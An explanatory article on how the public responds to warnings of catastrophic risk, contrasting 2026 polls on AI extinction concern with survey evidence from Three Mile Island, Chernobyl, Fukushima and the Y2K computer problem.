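# Public responses to warnings about AI incidents and catastrophic risk

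## What counts as a public response to a warning

The public response to a warning is what ordinary people believe, prioritise and do after hearing that a serious harm may be coming, or after seeing one begin. Social scientists have studied responses to reactor accidents, missile alerts and epidemics. In the 2020s they and polling organisations turned to artificial intelligence, where some warnings concern extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. Two American surveys from September 2026 give very different impressions of the public response to those warnings. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In Gallup's monthly series *Most Important Problem*, about 1% named technology of any kind as the country's most important problem.

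### Belief, salience and action

The two figures are compatible because the pollsters measured different things. Quinnipiac measured belief, or whether people agree that a danger is real. Its interviewers named a danger and asked how much it concerned people. Someone who had not thought about AI all month could honestly answer "somewhat concerned", an answer 35% gave. Gallup measures salience, or how high people rank an issue, unprompted, among all the issues they care about. Its interviewers ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", without naming any problems, and accept more than one answer.

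Some poll questions that appear to measure salience actually measure belief. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an October survey in which about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important that the US government keep AI under human control. Respondents rated each goal separately, so the result doesn't show how they ranked this goal against others. About as many gave the same rating to protecting the country's workforce, and majorities also gave it to limiting environmental harm and to growing the economy.

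A low salience score is also weak evidence about what people believe. In Gallup's September figures, terrorism stood at 1%, as did the environment, including climate change, yet few people would conclude that Americans doubt terrorism exists. Remote or rare dangers tend to rank below prices and bad government, and not only in the United States. In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries and areas, the economy, work, governance and safety ranked highest. A score of 1% is better evidence about what people will bring up with a candidate who does not mention AI first.

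Action is harder to define. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports an earlier survey from March, found that 80% of adults were concerned about AI. Over the preceding year, the share who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. This increase does not seem to be enough to show that the concern is shallow, because a person who fears that a future system will escape human control does not make that less likely by doing research without AI. Most useful responses to AI warnings are indirect, such as writing to a legislator, voting, donating, protesting or turning down a job, whereas a tsunami siren calls for an obvious action that each person can take alone. Anyone who calls the public passive therefore has to say first what people could have done.

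Support for a law expressed in a survey counts as a belief about what the government should do, not as an action. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 86% of respondents backed independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development, but they didn't have to give anything up to say so.

### Warnings, incidents and panic

A warning is a public statement that a harm will or may occur. An emergency phone alert and an open letter from scientists about a danger decades away are both warnings, but they differ greatly in how much time people have to respond and what they can do.

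An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted in a way its developers had not approved. Some incidents are also warning shots, meaning that they fall short of catastrophe but show that a larger danger is real. Calling an incident a warning shot is a judgement, since two people can agree on every detail of the incident and still disagree about whether it reveals a larger danger. Much of the public argument after an incident is about this question.

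Panic here has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech: flight or other action out of fear, without regard for others or for whether the action helps. A man who pushes children aside to reach an exit has panicked. Fear alone does not count, so the term excludes a frightened family that drives inland ahead of a hurricane.

Many people know these situations mainly from films, often through a rescue plot in which people first dismiss a warning, then accept it, and a hero or a united humanity averts the catastrophe in time. The plot implies that the public comes to believe a warning late but all at once, and that action follows directly from belief.

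### Four expectations

People who issue warnings, or decide whether to issue them, usually have some view of what the public will do. Four views are common, and each has a testable implication.

- People panic. Officials who hold this view have a reason to delay a warning or soften it. If they are right, frightened people should behave selfishly or uselessly in large numbers, which disaster researchers have long disputed.
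- People ignore warnings, or tire of them. These are different failures. If people never took the danger seriously, belief should be low from the start. If they have tired, belief should begin higher and drop after each alarm that no harm follows, a pattern known as the false-alarm effect.
- A visible incident wakes people up. This is the hope behind talk of warning shots. A jump in concern the week after an incident would support it only weakly; the stronger test is whether salience and action rise too, and whether they stay up.
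- Talk of distant catastrophe distracts from present harm. On this view people have a fixed stock of worry, and whatever goes to extinction comes out of what they had for fraud, bias or lost jobs. People who have just read about extinction should then care less about those harms than people who have not.

An incident might persuade most of the country that a danger is real without changing what people do about it. Both those who expected an awakening and those who expected indifference could then claim to have been right, the first group about belief and the second about action.

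### Why the number of deaths is a poor guide to public alarm

Psychologists have a fairly good account of which dangers frighten people. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) summarises a decade of studies in which volunteers rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to pesticides to nuclear power. They rated how risky each hazard was, along with qualities such as whether people ran the risk by choice, whether science understood it, and how much they dreaded it. The ratings formed two clusters. One, dread, combines a feeling of no control, the potential for mass death, and an unfair split between those who gain and those who bear the risk. The other, unfamiliarity, describes hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood by science, and potentially slow to cause harm. Dread mattered most. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier lay people judged it to be and the more strictly they wanted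 government to regulate it. Experts' judgements instead roughly tracked the number of people a hazard kills in a year.

Slovic argued that a train crash can kill many people and cause little stir beyond their families, because everyone understands trains and learns nothing new about them from the crash. But a small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country, because people take it as a sign that worse is on the way. Slovic called this the accident's signal value. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-wrote, built the idea into a wider framework to explain why events that technical experts consider minor can produce strong public concern and large social and economic effects. It proposes that hazards interact with psychology, institutions and culture in ways that can magnify or dampen the response.

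Advanced AI seems likely to score high on both of Slovic's bundles, but this is an inference, since these studies covered hazards of the 1970s and 1980s. If it holds, an AI incident with no victims could alarm people more than a long series of deadly but ordinary accidents. Volunteers gave their ratings with a list of hazards in front of them, so the ratings describe belief and do not predict how often people think about a dreaded hazard on a normal day. In 2026, for example, many people fear AI but hardly ever name it as a problem unless prompted.

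### How attention rises and falls

The best-known account of how public attention changes over time is the "issue-attention cycle", which the political scientist Anthony Downs described in a 1972 essay on the environment. It has five stages. In the pre-problem stage, the harm already exists and specialists may be alarmed, but the public is not interested. The second stage, which Downs called alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, often follows a dramatic event. People are shocked but confident that a determined effort will solve the problem. In the third stage, they begin to see what a solution would require, including what they themselves would have to give up. Interest declines gradually in the fourth stage, as some people lose heart, others get bored and a newer issue enters its own second stage. In the last, post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional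 revivals, but the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the enthusiasm remain.

Downs based all this on observation, without a data series. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, note that he was also unclear about how widely the cycle applies, writing in one place that it applies to most key domestic problems and in another that not all major social problems go through it. To test it, they recorded every creation, replacement and abolition of a US federal organisation that they could find between 1933 and 1982, 2,071 events in all. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came during the height of public concern or just after it. In the areas where they could compare both sides of a peak, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, which fits Downs's last stage rather well. Some of that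 increase may reflect the general growth of the federal government, and counting agencies does not measure how many citizens were worried. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat fading attention as proof that a warning failed, because much depends on what people managed to build while attention lasted.

### What the evidence can establish

A single poll measures opinion at one moment. Its published margin of error, 3.3 percentage points either way for the 1,397 adults in Quinnipiac's March survey, covers only chance differences in who was sampled. The effect of how a question is asked can be far larger. In September, Quinnipiac asked one question about AI and human survival, which people could answer without ranking their concerns, and another that made them choose between two worries. On the second question, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were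 more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. From the same interviews, a newspaper could accurately report that nearly three quarters of Americans fear AI may threaten human survival, or that only a third worry chiefly about AI acting on its own.

Another problem is agreement bias, in which some respondents agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, from politeness or because they have no view. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 think AI is dangerous, 40 think it is safe, and 20 have no opinion and agree with anything. Then 60 will agree that "AI is dangerous" and 60 will also agree that "AI is safe", so a pollster can get a majority for either statement. Quinnipiac's question on survival avoids the crudest form of this bias by offering two degrees of concern and two of unconcern. A stronger remedy is to make people choose between opposed statements, because the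 20 then have nothing to agree with. If they split evenly, the result is 50 to 50. *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts*, from the medical-research advocacy group Research!America, reports responses to a question of this kind, which set AI's potential to improve life against its risks to jobs, privacy and data. The group asked Americans this question in 2020, 2024 and 2026, and the share choosing the risks grew.

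Repeating a question in this way helps with wording generally, because any bias in the wording is the same each time. In Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of workers worried technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year before. Quinnipiac asked employed people about AI in particular and got 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. The margin on the second figure is 4.3 points. If the first sample was about as large, the margin on the difference is about six points (4.3 times the square root of two), so the nine-point rise exceeds it. Both pollsters found a rise despite asking different questions, which is more informative than either level on its own. Repeating a question can also weaken a claim that opinion has shifted. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives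 was 55% in March and 53% in September, although the later survey followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents.

Repeated polls reach new people each time, so they show only the net change. A three-point rise in worry may mean that 3% of the public became worried, or that 20% did while 17% stopped worrying. Panels, which re-interview the same people, can distinguish these cases and show whether people who became worried in spring had acted on it by autumn. But panel members drop out, and repeated interviews about AI may themselves get people thinking about it.

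Survey experiments can show what caused a change in opinion more reliably than polls or panels, which can't easily separate one cause from everything else that happened in the same months. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different texts or questions and compare the answers. Because chance alone decided who read what, any difference too large to be chance comes from the text or question. This makes survey experiments the natural way to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. But participants are shown a warning that many would have scrolled past at home, and they usually answer within minutes. An effect on their opinions may be gone in a week and may never change their behaviour.

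Only historical cases show how people behave at full scale, when the fear and the consequences are real. These cases are few and unlike one another, and none can be compared with an otherwise identical country where nobody heard the warning. Hindsight also distorts the record. When people act on a warning and the harm does not arrive, it can be very hard to tell afterwards whether they prevented it or it was never going to happen. The most useful cases are those in which pollsters had been asking the relevant question for some years before the event, so that answers from before and after can be compared.

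## Three Mile Island and opinion on nuclear power

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, a power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost coolant. Pollsters had been asking Americans about nuclear power for more than twenty years, so the accident is one of the few modern scares with comparable poll answers from before and after. Researchers also recorded what people living nearby did.

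*Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the accident as a mixture of equipment failure and human error. Operators overrode safety systems that could have limited the damage, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Very little dangerous radiation escaped. Federal scientists estimated that the highest dose a resident could have received was less than 100 millirems, a fifth of the annual limit for members of the public, and they expected about one extra cancer death within fifty miles. Most later studies of local cancer rates found little or no effect, although a University of North Carolina team disputed this in 1997.

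None of this was clear at the time. On Friday 30 March the governor, Richard Thornburgh, advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles of the plant to leave. Over the weekend engineers worried that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode. On Tuesday Harold Denton, the NRC's representative at the site, told reporters that the bubble had gone.

### Evacuation beyond the official advice

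That summer the NRC paid for a telephone survey of about 1,500 households in the region, and the agency's research director reported the main results in a memo, Budnitz (1980), in *Research Information Letter # 82*. About 144,000 people had left, 39% of those living within fifteen miles. Other surveys gave somewhat higher estimates. The governor had advised only pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and a five-mile circle has a ninth of the area of a fifteen-mile one. Some of the others must have left with family members who were covered by the advice, but this is unlikely to explain why 39% of people across the whole area left.

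On average, the evacuees went 100 miles and stayed away for five days, mostly with friends or relatives. The trip cost a typical household about $200. Most were home by 9 April, when Thornburgh withdrew his advice.

These people were frightened, but they do not seem to have panicked. A survey taken months later would miss the few drivers who forced others off the road, but on average the trips it recorded resembled unplanned family visits more than panicked flight. Residents also crowded into banks to withdraw cash in case they had to leave, which was sensible preparation.

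State officials nevertheless planned around the possibility of panic. Potassium iodide, taken in time, stops the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine. Within a week the federal government had shipped about 236,000 bottles of it to Harrisburg, and the federal health secretary urged the state to hand them out. Thornburgh refused. His health advisers had a good medical argument against distribution, since the estimated exposure was less than a hundredth of the level at which guidelines recommended the drug. But officials also feared that handing it out would set off a panic, and they worried about a "run" on the warehouse after a radio station threatened to reveal its location. The bottles stayed in storage, so nobody learned how residents would have reacted.

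Conflicting official statements are a more likely explanation than general distrust of government for why so many people went further than the advice. On the Saturday, a family living eight miles away could hear that the advice to leave did not apply to them, and also that the NRC's chairman was discussing a wider evacuation with reporters. Leaving early, before the roads filled, was a reasonable response to both. General distrust does not fit the survey results very well. In a local poll of 375 people during the first week of April, 69% approved of how the government was managing the emergency. In the NRC's household survey, 57% rated the information from Thornburgh as useful or extremely useful, and as many said so of the NRC's, but only 11% said the same of information from the company that ran the plant.

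Nobody knew during the week of the accident that the core had melted. Walker concludes that if the experts had known, they would have recommended a full evacuation, perhaps out to twenty miles, and Thornburgh would have ordered it. So the people who left did roughly what the authorities would have told them to do with better information. But leaving spared them almost no radiation, because the containment building held.

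### Opinion before and after the accident

Nationally, alarm was high in the first weeks. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls taken by January 1980, reports that 41% of Americans were "deeply disturbed" and 12% were extremely worried about their own or their family's safety. Depending on the question, 50% to 75% rejected the idea that the accident was a freak event. They took it as a sign of what else could go wrong, which is what Slovic meant by signal value.

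The clearest trend comes from Louis Harris's polling firm, which had asked since 1975 whether people favoured building more nuclear plants. In October 1978, 57% were in favour, and supporters led opponents by 26 points. Shortly after the accident the lead was one point. It recovered to 19 points by August, then disappeared for a time in the autumn, when a presidential commission published a harsh report on the accident. By January 1980 it was 12 points, which means a net shift since October 1978 of about seven people in every hundred from support to opposition. That change was real but small, given that the accident was then the worst in the history of commercial nuclear power.

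The low point may also have been brief. In a Harris poll cited by Walker, taken on 4 and 5 April while the reactor was still in the news every night, supporters led by 52% to 42%.

Other polls seem to show a much larger fall. The *New York Times* and CBS News found 69% in favour of more plants in July 1977 and 46% in April 1979. But these polls were 21 months apart, so some of the fall may have happened before the accident. Answers to a different question, on whether people would accept a nuclear plant in their own community, show how much opinion can change over such a period.

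| Date | Pollster | Would accept a local plant | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | Gallup | 42% | 45% |
| July 1977 | *New York Times*–CBS | 55% | 33% |
| October 1978 | Harris | 35% | 56% |
| April 1979 | *New York Times*–CBS | 38% | 56% |
| April 1979 | Gallup | 33% | 60% |
| June 1986 | Gallup | 23% | 73% |

Harris found a majority against local plants in October 1978, five months before the accident. Taken alone, the two *New York Times*–CBS polls would suggest that the accident turned a majority for local plants into a majority against them. The pollsters worded their questions differently, as the gap between the first two rows suggests, so small differences in the table mean little, but the shift between 1977 and October 1978 is too large to dismiss.

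Answers about safety changed little. In Harris polls, the share of respondents who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose two points between October 1978 and the week after the accident, to 30%. The share who called them "very safe" fell five points, but the combined share for "very" and "somewhat" safe rose from 64% to 67%.

Warnings must have been part of what changed people's minds before the accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had argued since 1971 that emergency cooling systems might fail and let a core melt. Its leaders were disappointed by how little coverage they got, and in late 1972 they recruited Ralph Nader, the country's best-known consumer advocate. Nader was soon telling about three million viewers of a television talk show that the risks of nuclear power outweighed the benefits. By one estimate,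 print coverage of nuclear issues grew by 400% between 1972 and 1976. There were also rising costs and local disputes in those years, so no one can say how much the warnings contributed. But opposition grew while the accident they described was still hypothetical, which counts against the view that only a visible incident can move the public.

Most Americans who turned against new plants did not want to close the existing ones. In a Gallup survey of 6–9 April, 65% opposed shutting down all operating reactors, and 63% thought it at least somewhat important to build more. Across twelve questions that linked new plants to a statement about safety, opposition varied by 40 percentage points depending on how much reassurance the question contained. None of these questions measured how much people were thinking about nuclear power, because the interviewer always raised the subject.

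A rally against nuclear power in Washington on 6 May 1979 drew an estimated 65,000 to 75,000 people, more than any earlier American protest on the issue. When the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in October 1985, after six years of legal and regulatory dispute, only about fifty demonstrators came.

Press attention may explain the dips and recoveries. Alan Mazur, a professor of public affairs quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994), held that public opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the volume of reporting. The Harris series fits this fairly well, since support recovered over the summer and fell again when the commission's report put the accident back on front pages. The years before 1979 fit less well, unless the growth in coverage after 1972 explains those too.

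### What Chernobyl added

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned. Thirty-one workers died soon afterward, and the authorities permanently resettled about 130,000 people. An ABC News–*Washington Post* poll the next month found that 78% of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants, but 54% also opposed closing the ones already running.

The long-run effect is harder to establish than these figures suggest, and two accounts of it attributed to the subject's leading scholar, the sociologist Eugene Rosa, differ. Rosa's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* summarises the longest series of polls as large majority support before Three Mile Island, ambivalence after it, and firm opposition once Chernobyl "crystallized" opinion. *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, a reporter's article in IEEE Spectrum from about the same time, summarises Rosa's analysis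 as showing that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, alongside the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect.

The share of Gallup respondents who wanted nuclear operations cut back until stricter rules were in place was 40% in 1976, 66% just after Three Mile Island, 55% in 1980 and 66% again after Chernobyl. Chernobyl was a far worse accident, but it only brought opinion back to its 1979 peak. Opposition to a local plant was 13 points higher in 1986 than in 1979, but there was no reading in between, so some or most of that rise could have come before Chernobyl. The figures are inconclusive, but it seems safest to say that Chernobyl hardened an opposition that was already large.

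That opposition did not last either. Gallup found that 62% of Americans favoured nuclear power in 2010 and 44% in 2016, and attributed the fall mainly to cheap oil and gas. Bisconti (2022), in *Record High Public Support for Nuclear Energy*, reported the strongest support in a series of surveys that began in 1983.

### Fukushima and the people interviewed twice

Every comparison so far is between different samples of people. The accident at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami wrecked a nuclear plant in March 2011, happened during a panel study. For *Acceptance of nuclear power*, Siegrist and Visschers (2013) sent questionnaires to people in German-speaking Switzerland in autumn 2010, then to the same people immediately after the accident and again in October 2011. In total, 463 people answered all three times. The first two rounds were only about five months apart, so other causes had much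 less time to affect the results than in the American comparison of 1977 with 1979.

Acceptance of nuclear power fell, though *Public preference of electricity options* (2014), a later study of Swiss attitudes, describes the drop as only moderate. People who complete three questionnaires on energy probably have firmer views than those who stop after one, so the panel may understate how much the wider public's views changed. A separate Swiss survey, *Understanding Attitudes Toward Nuclear Energy After the Fukushima Accident*, found that acceptance remained lower in 2013. According to *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, Swiss newspaper coverage of nuclear power's benefits was back near its earlier level within a year, although the drawbacks continued to get plenty of attention.

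The response to the Fukushima accident varied widely between countries. Support for nuclear power and trust in it collapsed in Japan, while British attitudes hardly changed. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, which uses a survey of more than 23,000 people in 41 countries, found larger falls in support in countries closer to Japan and in those with new reactors under construction. Whether a country already had nuclear power made no difference.

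Germany made the largest policy change. In October 2010 its government had decided to abandon a planned nuclear phase-out. After Fukushima it quickly shut seven of its seventeen reactors and announced that the rest would close by 2022. *Fukushima effects in Germany*, which combines a panel survey with an analysis of news coverage, found that both public opinion and coverage had changed. But Germany's parties had been fighting over the phase-out for a decade, a law for it already existed, and the governing parties were afraid of losing votes. In a country without that history, a similar change of opinion might have led only to an inquiry.

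Earlier cases follow the same pattern. Austrians voted to ban nuclear power in 1978, before any of these accidents. Italy ended its programme after a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl. Swedes voted for a phase-out soon after Three Mile Island, but the first reactor did not close until 1999, and a poll that June found that 82% of Swedes wanted to keep their reactors running.

France was a notable exception. In polls taken after Three Mile Island and collected in Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*, 76% of French respondents called the accident serious or catastrophic, and only 13% thought their own country was immune from a similar one. Yet opposition to nuclear power in France, which had been declining since 1977, continued to decline.

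### Whether the accident ended reactor building in the United States

Many people remember Three Mile Island as the event that stopped American nuclear power. In *Nuclear Power*, Cohen and Lichter blamed activists, worried citizens and above all the mass media for the lack of new reactor orders after 1979. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident halted the growth of the reactor fleet and held back research, leading to 2.3 million premature deaths from fossil fuels that nuclear power could have replaced.

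The decline in American reactor orders began before the accident. Utilities bought 23 reactors in 1971, 39 in 1972 and 44 in 1973, but only 11 in total from 1975 to 1978. The 1973 oil crisis had pushed up inflation and borrowing costs, which hurt nuclear plants more than coal plants because nuclear plants cost much more to build. An economic slump had also slowed the growth in demand for electricity. Poberejsky and Gex start from a goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, which was the government's forecast in 1973. By 1978, before the accident, officials had reduced that forecast to 500 at most and possibly about 200.

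*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) makes the fullest case for the economic explanation. Utilities made about 40% of all their reactor cancellations before 1979, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. They normally aim for 15% to 20% more generating capacity than their customers need at peak times, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around the time of the accident. Builders in France, Germany and Britain also ran into delays and rising costs without a comparable accident at home.

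Koomey and Hultman accept that new safety rules after Three Mile Island raised costs and delayed some plants then under construction. Their figures also show that about 60% of cancellations came in 1979 or later, and the accident may have caused some of those. There is strong evidence that it did not cause the collapse in orders, because the collapse came first. The order data cannot show whether the accident prevented a recovery in the 1980s, once interest rates came down, but with that much spare capacity, utilities had little reason to order reactors of any kind.

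Public opposition could have slowed the growth of nuclear power even if the accident did not. By 1975 the business magazine *Forbes* credited the antinuclear movement with slowing the industry's expansion through lawsuits and licensing hearings. A few hundred people could sustain these campaigns without majority support in the polls.

### The China Syndrome

Twelve days before the accident, Columbia Pictures released *The China Syndrome*, a thriller in which a television reporter witnesses a near-disaster at a Californian nuclear plant. An engineer at the plant discovers dangerous construction faults. When the company ignores him, he seizes the control room to make the faults public, and police shoot him dead. In one scene, a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area "the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable. The film opened in more than 600 cinemas, and within two weeks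 Columbia reported its best takings ever for a release outside the holidays.

Both sides in the nuclear debate expected *The China Syndrome* to change minds. A reviewer in *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, predicted that the film would undo two decades of industry advertising, and pronuclear groups sent information packs to newsrooms to counter it. Jane Fonda, who starred in the film as a reporter, spoke at the May antinuclear rally in Washington.

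These are predictions and anecdotes, and evidence that the film changed opinion is very thin. Separating its effect from the accident's would take interviews from the twelve days between the two, preferably with both people who had seen the film and people who had not. The poll series have no interviews from those days. Between October 1978 and early April 1979, the share answering "not so safe" in Harris's polls changed by two points, and opposition to local plants stayed about the same. Unless the effects of the film and the accident cancelled out, the film can't have had much effect on either question. It could have had more effect on support for building new plants, which fell sharply for a time, but only a minority had seen the film, while almost everyone had heard about the accident. Experiments that randomly assign people to watch a film avoid this problem, but the ones on films about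 catastrophe came later and dealt with other dangers.

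## The Year 2000 computer problem

Unlike Three Mile Island, where people were reacting to an accident, the Year 2000 computer problem (also called Y2K or the millennium bug) gave them only a warning and a date to react to. Many programs stored years as two digits, such as "75" for 1975, and could read "00" as 1900 on 1 January 2000. A program that calculated ages by subtraction would have given a customer born in 1960 an age of 39 in 1999 and minus 60 in 2000. Some programs would have stopped running because of such a number, while others would have continued and passed the error to other systems.

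The habit of storing years as two digits dated from punched cards, which had little room. Engineers interviewed for an oral history by Columbia Engineering recalled that many early databases copied the layout of the cards. Two more characters per record would have been affordable by then, but few people were planning that far ahead. Lifts, power stations and medical devices also contained small built-in computers (embedded systems), and when repair work began nobody knew which of them depended on the date.

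### Warnings, repairs and costs

Specialists knew about the fault long before the public did. Robert Bemer, who helped create the programming language COBOL, warned of it early, but his advice was ignored, according to a podcast from the security company Cybereason. Politicians took up the problem late, with Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioning a study in 1996. He urged President Clinton to put someone in charge, which Clinton did in February 1998. That year the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, warned that people were still underestimating the problem and that significant economic harm was likely. In February 1999 the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that half of small and medium-sized businesses and more than 90% of doctors' offices had not addressed it yet.

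Predictions varied widely. The economist Ed Yardeni argued in his *Y2K Book* (1998) that the odds of a recession were rising. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls fears of power cuts, dry taps and lost bank records. A few people expected the end of civilisation and reportedly built bunkers.

Nobody knows what the repairs cost. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates ran from about $200 billion, for private organisations alone, to $500 billion.

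### Worry and preparation before the date

In June 1998, 48% of Americans expected major problems and 47% only minor ones, according to Gallup's *Most Americans Calm And Collected* (1998). Interviewers did not offer "no problems" as an answer until December 1998, when Gallup (1999) began a series of five polls that also asked about preparations.

| | Dec 1998 | Mar 1999 | Aug 1999 | Nov 1999 | Dec 1999 |
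|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard "a great deal" about Y2K | 39% | 56% | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Expected major problems | 34% | 21% | 11% | 12% | 7% |
| Expected major problems for themselves | 14% | 9% | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Had stockpiled food and water, or would | 26% | 39% | 36% | 40% | 42% |
| Had withdrawn a large amount of cash, or would | 31% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 21% |
| Would avoid flying | 47% | 54% | 43% | 55% | 51% |

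Worry fell as the date approached, even though more people had heard about the problem. Reassurance from banks may have helped. Gallup's *Attitudes and Prospective Behavior of Banking Consumers Concerning Y2K* (1999), a survey for the US banking authorities, found that 24% of customers had received information about Y2K from their bank by March 1999 and 70% by December. Over the same months, the share who thought cash machines would probably or definitely fail dropped from 43% to 19%. But the banks were also repairing their systems, so customers may have worried less because the risk had fallen.

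Stockpiling rose while worry fell. Most of the rise came between December 1998 and March 1999, and the later changes are small enough to be due to chance. People can also store water without expecting a disaster. In December 1999, 70% of people expected minor problems, and a few bottles and tins are a cheap precaution against those.

Gallup read this list of precautions to only half of its sample. It asked the other half an open question about their plans and got much lower figures. About 20% mentioned food, 20% mentioned water, and 51% planned nothing. Only 1% mentioned not flying, compared with 51% of those who heard the list. Most people would not have flown that week anyway, so they could agree to avoid flying without changing their plans.

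The unprompted answers were the better guide to behaviour. In CBS News' *Poll* (2000), taken on 2 January, about a quarter of adults said they had stocked up on food or water, and 61% said they had done nothing. *Rejection of crisis information*, a survey of one southern US state two months before the date, called the public relatively apathetic and found that people saw no risk to themselves. "Apathetic" seems harsh, given that perhaps one household in four nationwide had stored supplies even though hardly anyone expected a serious problem.

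Cash is the only precaution for which there is evidence beyond what people told interviewers. In the banking survey, 62% said in March that they would definitely or probably keep extra cash. The share was 39% in October, according to the Federal Reserve's *Gallup poll reports public confidence in banking Y2K readiness* (1999), and 44% by mid-December. About half of those planning to keep extra cash expected to withdraw less than $500. Lambert and Stanton's *Opportunities and Challenges of the U.S. Dollar as an Increasingly Global Currency* reports that currency in circulation reached $601 billion in December 1999, 22% more than a year earlier. At its usual growth rate of 8%, it would have been about $532 billion, or roughly $70 billion less. Much of the extra cash returned to the Federal Reserve within three months.

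The $70 billion overstates what ordinary Americans withdrew, because it includes dollars held abroad and cash in the banks' own vaults. The Federal Reserve had sent out more than $80 billion in the last quarter of 1999 in case of a run, but its officials saw little evidence of major withdrawals over the New Year weekend, American Banker (2000) reported. Wells Fargo, a large bank, told the Los Angeles Times (*As Y2K Fears Subside, So Do Cash Demands*) that it had noticed an unusual surge in the spring, not in December. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, reported that at least one bank worldwide ran out of cash and closed for a day, but it found no real panic anywhere.

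### Why a quiet New Year proved little

Very little went wrong when the date changed. The Senate Special Committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists delayed Medicare payments, double charges on some credit cards, a degraded spy satellite system and trouble with emergency phone lines in several places. Technicians fixed most faults quickly, and none caused serious disruption. In the CBS poll, 1% of Americans said they had experienced a problem.

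Officials took this as proof that the repairs had worked, while sceptics took it as proof that there had been little to repair. The quiet night could not settle the matter, because it would have looked the same whether the repairs had prevented the harm or there had been no danger. Someone in 1999 might have thought the danger equally likely to be real or imaginary, and given the repairs a 90% chance of working if it was real. For that person, a quiet night was 90% likely if the danger was real and certain if it was imaginary, so it should have raised the probability that the danger was imaginary only from 50% to about 53%.

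Unrepaired systems are much better evidence of whether the danger was real than repaired ones. If it was real, an unprepared country might have had a 20% chance of avoiding serious trouble. Seeing that country avoid it should raise your belief that the danger was not real from 50% to about 83%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument about Y2K soon focused on Italy, which had prepared little.

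### Countries and firms that prepared little

In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2004) accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems but argues that most of the money was wasted. He thinks most organisations should have waited for faults to appear and then repaired them, an approach called "fix on failure", with full checks only for a few critical systems. He had doubted the danger in newspaper columns in 1998 and 1999, so his scepticism did not rely on hindsight.

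Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. Months before the New Year, its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Much of eastern Europe did almost nothing to prepare, and small businesses in the United States were often unprepared too. None of these countries or businesses had serious trouble, and Quiggin points out that countries relying on old computers should have fared worst if the usual account of the fault was right.

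Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available earlier. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999, partly because many organisations' financial year 2000 began then. Nobody reported a critical failure that year, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero. The lack of reported failures was a good reason to worry less, but it could not rule out a handful in 2000. On Gartner's proportions, if three independent critical failures were expected in 2000, one or two would have been expected in 1999, with about a one-in-five chance of seeing none.

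The people who had done the repairs had several replies. John Koskinen, who ran the American effort, said in an interview carried by the Co-Intelligence Institute that less prepared countries depended less on computers and could learn from those that had started earlier. The first point holds for very poor countries but not for Italy. The Cooperation Center tried to support it with an index of spending adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, which ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Center presented this as a smaller gap than the critics supposed, but a ratio of about 160 to one after the adjustment supports the critics' case more than the Center's.

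Koskinen's point about learning is better. In 1996 it cost one or two dollars to repair a line of code, and by the end automated tools had cut that to a few cents. The cost of repairing an accounting program of 300,000 lines would have fallen from at least $300,000 to perhaps $9,000. Late starters also knew which devices they could ignore. In late 1998 experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail, and a year later, after testing, they expected 0.001%. According to an article in The Conversation, software companies' repairs also reached customers worldwide, including those who had made no effort. The Senate committee also thought that outsiders had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999.

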